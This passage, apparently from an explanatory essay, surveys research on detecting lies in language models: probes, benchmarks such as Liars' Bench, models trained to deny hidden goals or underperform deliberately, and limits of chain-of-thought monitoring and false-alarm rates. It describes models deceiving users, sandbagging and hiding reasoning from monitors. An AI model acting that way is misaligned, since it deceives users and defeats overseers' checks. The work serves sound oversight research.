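More recently, researchers have trained probes on answers instead of isolated statements. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" after a model's answer, filled in "No" as its reply, and applied a probe at that point. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill's team reported almost perfect separation of deceptive answers from ordinary ones. In one of the team's scenarios, the model plays a trading bot that can trade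 on an inside tip and must then answer its boss's questions about it.

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released later that year, sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Detectors that worked on one kind of lie often failed on another, especially when nothing in the transcript showed that the answer was a lie. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 examples from a different collection, which contains fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench.

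The table gives AUROC values for Mistral Small 3.1 at a layer two thirds of the way through the network. AUROC here is the chance that a random lie gets a higher lie score than a random honest answer. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same test set. That probe also used a follow-up question, so the two columns are not exactly comparable.

| Lie | Trained on the other collection | Trained on the same kind of lie |
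|---|---|---|
| About the model's own identity, as instructed | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to somebody with a harmful aim | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The activations evidently contained information that separates lies from honest answers, but probes trained on other lies did not detect it reliably. An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing, because it means the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in 87 per cent of pairs. Reversing the scores would make this a fairly good detector, but a tester would need known lies of that kind to discover this. Using a layer nearer the start of the network raised the probe's AUROC for wrong answers to harmful questions from 0.31 to 0.64.

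A change of writing style can have a similar effect. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style changed. Training on varied styles restored the AUROC to about 0.98, even for styles absent from the training data. This suggests that testers can avoid the failure, provided they foresee what might vary.

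In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared probes with simpler ways of detecting lies. They used five settings in which Claude models give dishonest answers. In one, they had trained the model to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. The detection methods could use unrelated examples of truth and falsehood, but no labelled examples from the five settings, because a tester facing a new kind of lie would have none.

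Showing a model its own transcript and asking whether it contained falsehoods gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method, which used a version of the model with extra honesty training to judge the transcripts, reached 0.88. Linear probes did worse than simple prompting. But Wang and colleagues had not trained their models to defend the lies consistently in different settings, including when acting as the judge. A system that did so could also give a false judgement of the transcript, so these results favour asking over probing only for models that don't continue the deception when judging.

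Training a model to detect lies has also had limited success. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained models from the Gemma 3 family to answer "Did you lie?" correctly. On kinds of lies included in the training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other kinds it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting without training. Transfer between kinds of lies seemed to depend on surface similarity. For example, training on a model's false claims that it couldn't draw pictures out of text characters helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, which also involve pretending to be unable to do something.

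### The same denial from two models

The best results for probes come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half with a falsehood and half without. Most of the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the same transcript. For example, the assistant answers honestly, the user asks "Did you answer accurately?", and the assistant says "No". Testers can label such cases without knowing anything about the model being tested, so they can make many of them.

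The researchers then tested the probes on lies that no reader of the transcript could identify. They used eight versions of the model Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. When two versions deny the same goal but only one has it, only that version is lying, even though both use the same words. In one such comparison, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

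To score a denial, Hollinsworth and colleagues added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and ran the probe twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the reply and once with "No". The score is the difference between the two outputs, which removes the effect of anything else in the conversation that raises both equally.

The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 on two with goals relating to gender, and 0.63 on one trained to underperform in mathematics. A much simpler method did about as well overall. It compared the probabilities that the model gave to "No" and "Yes" as replies to the follow-up question, and its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. These probabilities can reveal a lie even if "Yes" remains the more likely reply, because the method depends only on how their relative size differs between answers.

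In one of the eight versions, the probe's reading depends heavily on the conversation. This model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs if the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. It denies the hidden goal to both groups. At a threshold that gives false alarms on 2 per cent of honest answers, the probe caught 94 per cent of the model's denials to enterprise customers but only 2 per cent of its denials to free users.

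Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona serving free users may believe it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe worked correctly in both settings. But a tester who probed only the free version would have missed that the model was deceiving paying customers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on political questions that developers in China train their models to answer with the official line. Marks and Nanda (2026) and their co-authors had argued that such models are a more natural test than models trained to lie. The Qwen3 models they studied frequently gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answered correctly, so they seem to have the suppressed knowledge. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. This is weaker evidence than the paired denials, because the false answers are worded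 differently from the true ones, and the researchers left out answers that their judge model rated neither clearly truthful nor clearly false.

### Testing a detector requires known lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need answers they already know to be honest or dishonest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack good examples, particularly of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. To label an answer as strategic deception, a tester must already know what the system believes and what it is trying to do, which is what the detector is meant to help find out.

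Misleading behaviour can come from a plan to deceive or from a learned reflex. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be trying to fool its owner or may only have learned that whining opens the door. To find out which, a tester could see whether the dog changes tactics when the owner looks sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have no view about what Alice will believe. A detector that catches one of these kinds of behaviour may miss the other.

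Testers can avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, but they still have to know what the model believes. Usually they ask it a question neutrally, as Ren and colleagues do in MASK, and assume that its belief stays the same when they add pressure. Smith and colleagues give an example where this assumption probably fails. They told Google's Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini readily dropped the roles in MASK when told to stop role-playing, but the researchers found it very difficult to get it to drop the Qwen identity. Telling Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They conclude that the original prompt probably changed Gemini's belief, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

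They also tried an early version of a Liars' Bench question in which a user says that the correct answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a single-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. The label "deceptive" hardly fits these answers, because the model immediately disclosed what it was doing.

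Such doubts affect a large share of the labels. Hopkins and colleagues labelled answers by whether they changed under pressure, then had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, which changed about 25 per cent of them. Many supposed cases of flattery turned out to be random changes of answer. The researchers say they find it difficult to trust even their best labels. If a quarter of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect detector will seem to be right only 75 per cent of the time, and a detector that has learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes will seem better than it is.

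### Planting the belief first

Testers could avoid some of this uncertainty by implanting a belief and then training the model to deny it. But Slocum and colleagues found that the depth of implanted beliefs varied, so testers have to check each one. Smith and colleagues point out that this check requires the same methods as checking any other belief. It may be even harder once the model has been trained to hide the belief, because its answers no longer reveal it. They suggest using beliefs that affect more than the model's statements. For example, a model that has learned the user's gender may adapt its advice while refusing to admit that it knows.

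Cooney, Africa and Irving report in *Did you lie?* that existing models trained to lie often can't be shown to believe the opposite of what they say. This makes earlier results hard to interpret. If a probe fails to flag such a model's statement as a lie, the probe may be bad, or the model may have come to believe the statement. Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new models and used the models' written reasoning to confirm their hidden beliefs.

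Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe had an AUROC of only 0.63 on the model trained to underperform in mathematics. They argue that this doesn't count against the probe, because the model may not have believed that it had a hidden goal when they asked. They have some independent evidence for this, since the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming. But they need such evidence each time they use this explanation, because testers who blame the labels whenever a detector fails can never discover that the detector is bad.

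They also examined this model with activation oracles, which turn a network's activations into ordinary text. Sutradhar and Roger note that these and another tool, natural language autoencoders, go further than the older logit lens, which lists single words that the activations point towards. A description such as "the model is hiding a goal" would be easier to understand than a score of 0.8. But it is another statement that may be false, and testers need cases with known activations and beliefs to find out how often such descriptions are right.

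### Written reasoning as a partial window

Smith and colleagues think a response can generally be labeled deceptive without ambiguity if the model's written reasoning contains a plan to deceive the user. The most sophisticated examples of deception they know of in current models relied on written reasoning, because models are much less capable without it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about elaborate schemes than about a one-word false denial, which requires no planning.

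Reasoning that contains no such plan is weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose lying models write down their plan to lie 80 per cent of the time and honest models never write one. If a tester finds no plan, the odds that the answer is a lie fall to one fifth of what they were. If lying models write down the plan only 20 per cent of the time, the odds fall only to four fifths of what they were. The tester can't estimate how often lying models write down their plans from the lies that written reasoning has exposed, because those don't include lies whose plans were never written down. For the same reason, monitoring written reasoning can't show how often models recognise a test without mentioning it.

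The share may also fall over time. Models are becoming able to do more without writing anything down, and Smith and colleagues add that models may learn to reason in a code or stop reasoning in natural language. Training is another risk, because if a reward depends on what the written reasoning contains, a model can learn to leave out whatever lowers the reward and otherwise behave as before. Hollinsworth and colleagues refer to several cases in which developers accidentally put this kind of pressure on models' reasoning.

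Written explanations can also be wrong without concealing anything. Hopkins and colleagues used examples to teach models that a star marks the correct answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. When asked for the best way to record data about fish, a model chose the starred "a graph" instead of the correct "a chart". It explained that a graph is best for comparing measurements and didn't mention the star. The researchers counted this as a lie but also suggested that whatever produces the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. In that case, the model would have made up the explanation with no way to recognise that it was false.

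This also limits what the tests of hidden goals can show. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the written reasoning before applying their probes, but they had used it to select the examples. They kept only lies that a monitor had detected from the reasoning, and honest denials that it had not flagged. The results are therefore weaker evidence about lies that the model never wrote down, for which a probe would be most useful, than about lies that appeared in its reasoning.

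### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of lies and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are lies and the detector catches 90 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms on the 99,900 honest answers. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are right.

This is the same effect as with Laplace's urn. An alarm multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.90/0.01 = 90, but the odds started at only 1 to 999. The next table shows the share of alarms that are right for other rates, assuming the detector still catches 90 per cent of lies.

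| Share of answers that are lies | 1% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% |

Researchers usually test detectors on sets in which lies are common, often half of the examples. The probe that detected 94 per cent of the Bird Labs denials had an AUROC of 0.997 and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 4.5 per cent of its alarms would be right. Hollinsworth and colleagues themselves warn that false positives may be a problem in realistic use.

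A detector that is too weak to show that a particular answer is a lie can still show that a system lies often. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 10,000 honest answers produce about 100 alarms, give or take 20. If one answer in 100 is a lie and the detector catches 90 per cent of lies, the expected number is 189. The tester then has good evidence that something is wrong, without knowing which answers are lies. But this works only if the false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent. If clients start asking new kinds of questions and the rate rises to 2 per cent, 10,000 answers will produce about 200 alarms even if none are lies.

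### The record an instrument needs

On Sosa's account, we have to use an instrument before we can trust it, and a lie detector is an instrument. In some ways, its track record is easier to compile than a speaker's. If nearly all ordinary answers are honest, a developer can estimate the detector's false-alarm rate from the share of those answers that set it off, without checking any facts. Testers can also produce lies of some kinds in large numbers, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did. And a probe has no goals that would lead it to perform well only when it is being tested.

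Finding out how many real lies the detector catches is much harder. By the arithmetic used for the lawyers in Bogotá, catching all of 29 known lies would show that it misses fewer than 10 per cent. If one answer in 1,000 is a lie, the lawyers would have to look up about 29,000 answers to find that many, compared with the 299 needed to check the chatbot's own reliability to within 1 per cent. They would also have to show that each false answer was a lie and not a mistake. Testing the detector on lies produced for the purpose avoids this work, but the record then covers only lies of that kind, and the Liars' Bench results show how poorly such a record can predict performance on other kinds.

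The record also applies only to the model on which the probe was tested. Activations differ between models, so testers have to train and check a probe again for each new model. And if a developer uses the detector's score as a reward in training, fewer alarms may mean either that the model lies less or that its lies no longer set off the detector. Sutradhar and Roger had the same difficulty after they rewarded a model for doing well on their own measure of belief.

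The legal advice centre may not be able to use a probe, because companies that offer chatbots online usually don't let customers read the model's activations. The lawyers would then have to trust the developer's report of what the probe found, as with a benchmark score.

If the developer does share the alarms, the lawyers can use them to choose which answers to look up. Out of 10,000 answers with ten lies, a detector with the rates above would flag about 109, nine of them lies. At ten minutes each, the lawyers could check these in about 18 hours, whereas the same number of randomly chosen answers would probably contain no lies. They would still need to check some of the answers the detector didn't flag, to find lies it missed and honest mistakes, which it isn't meant to catch.
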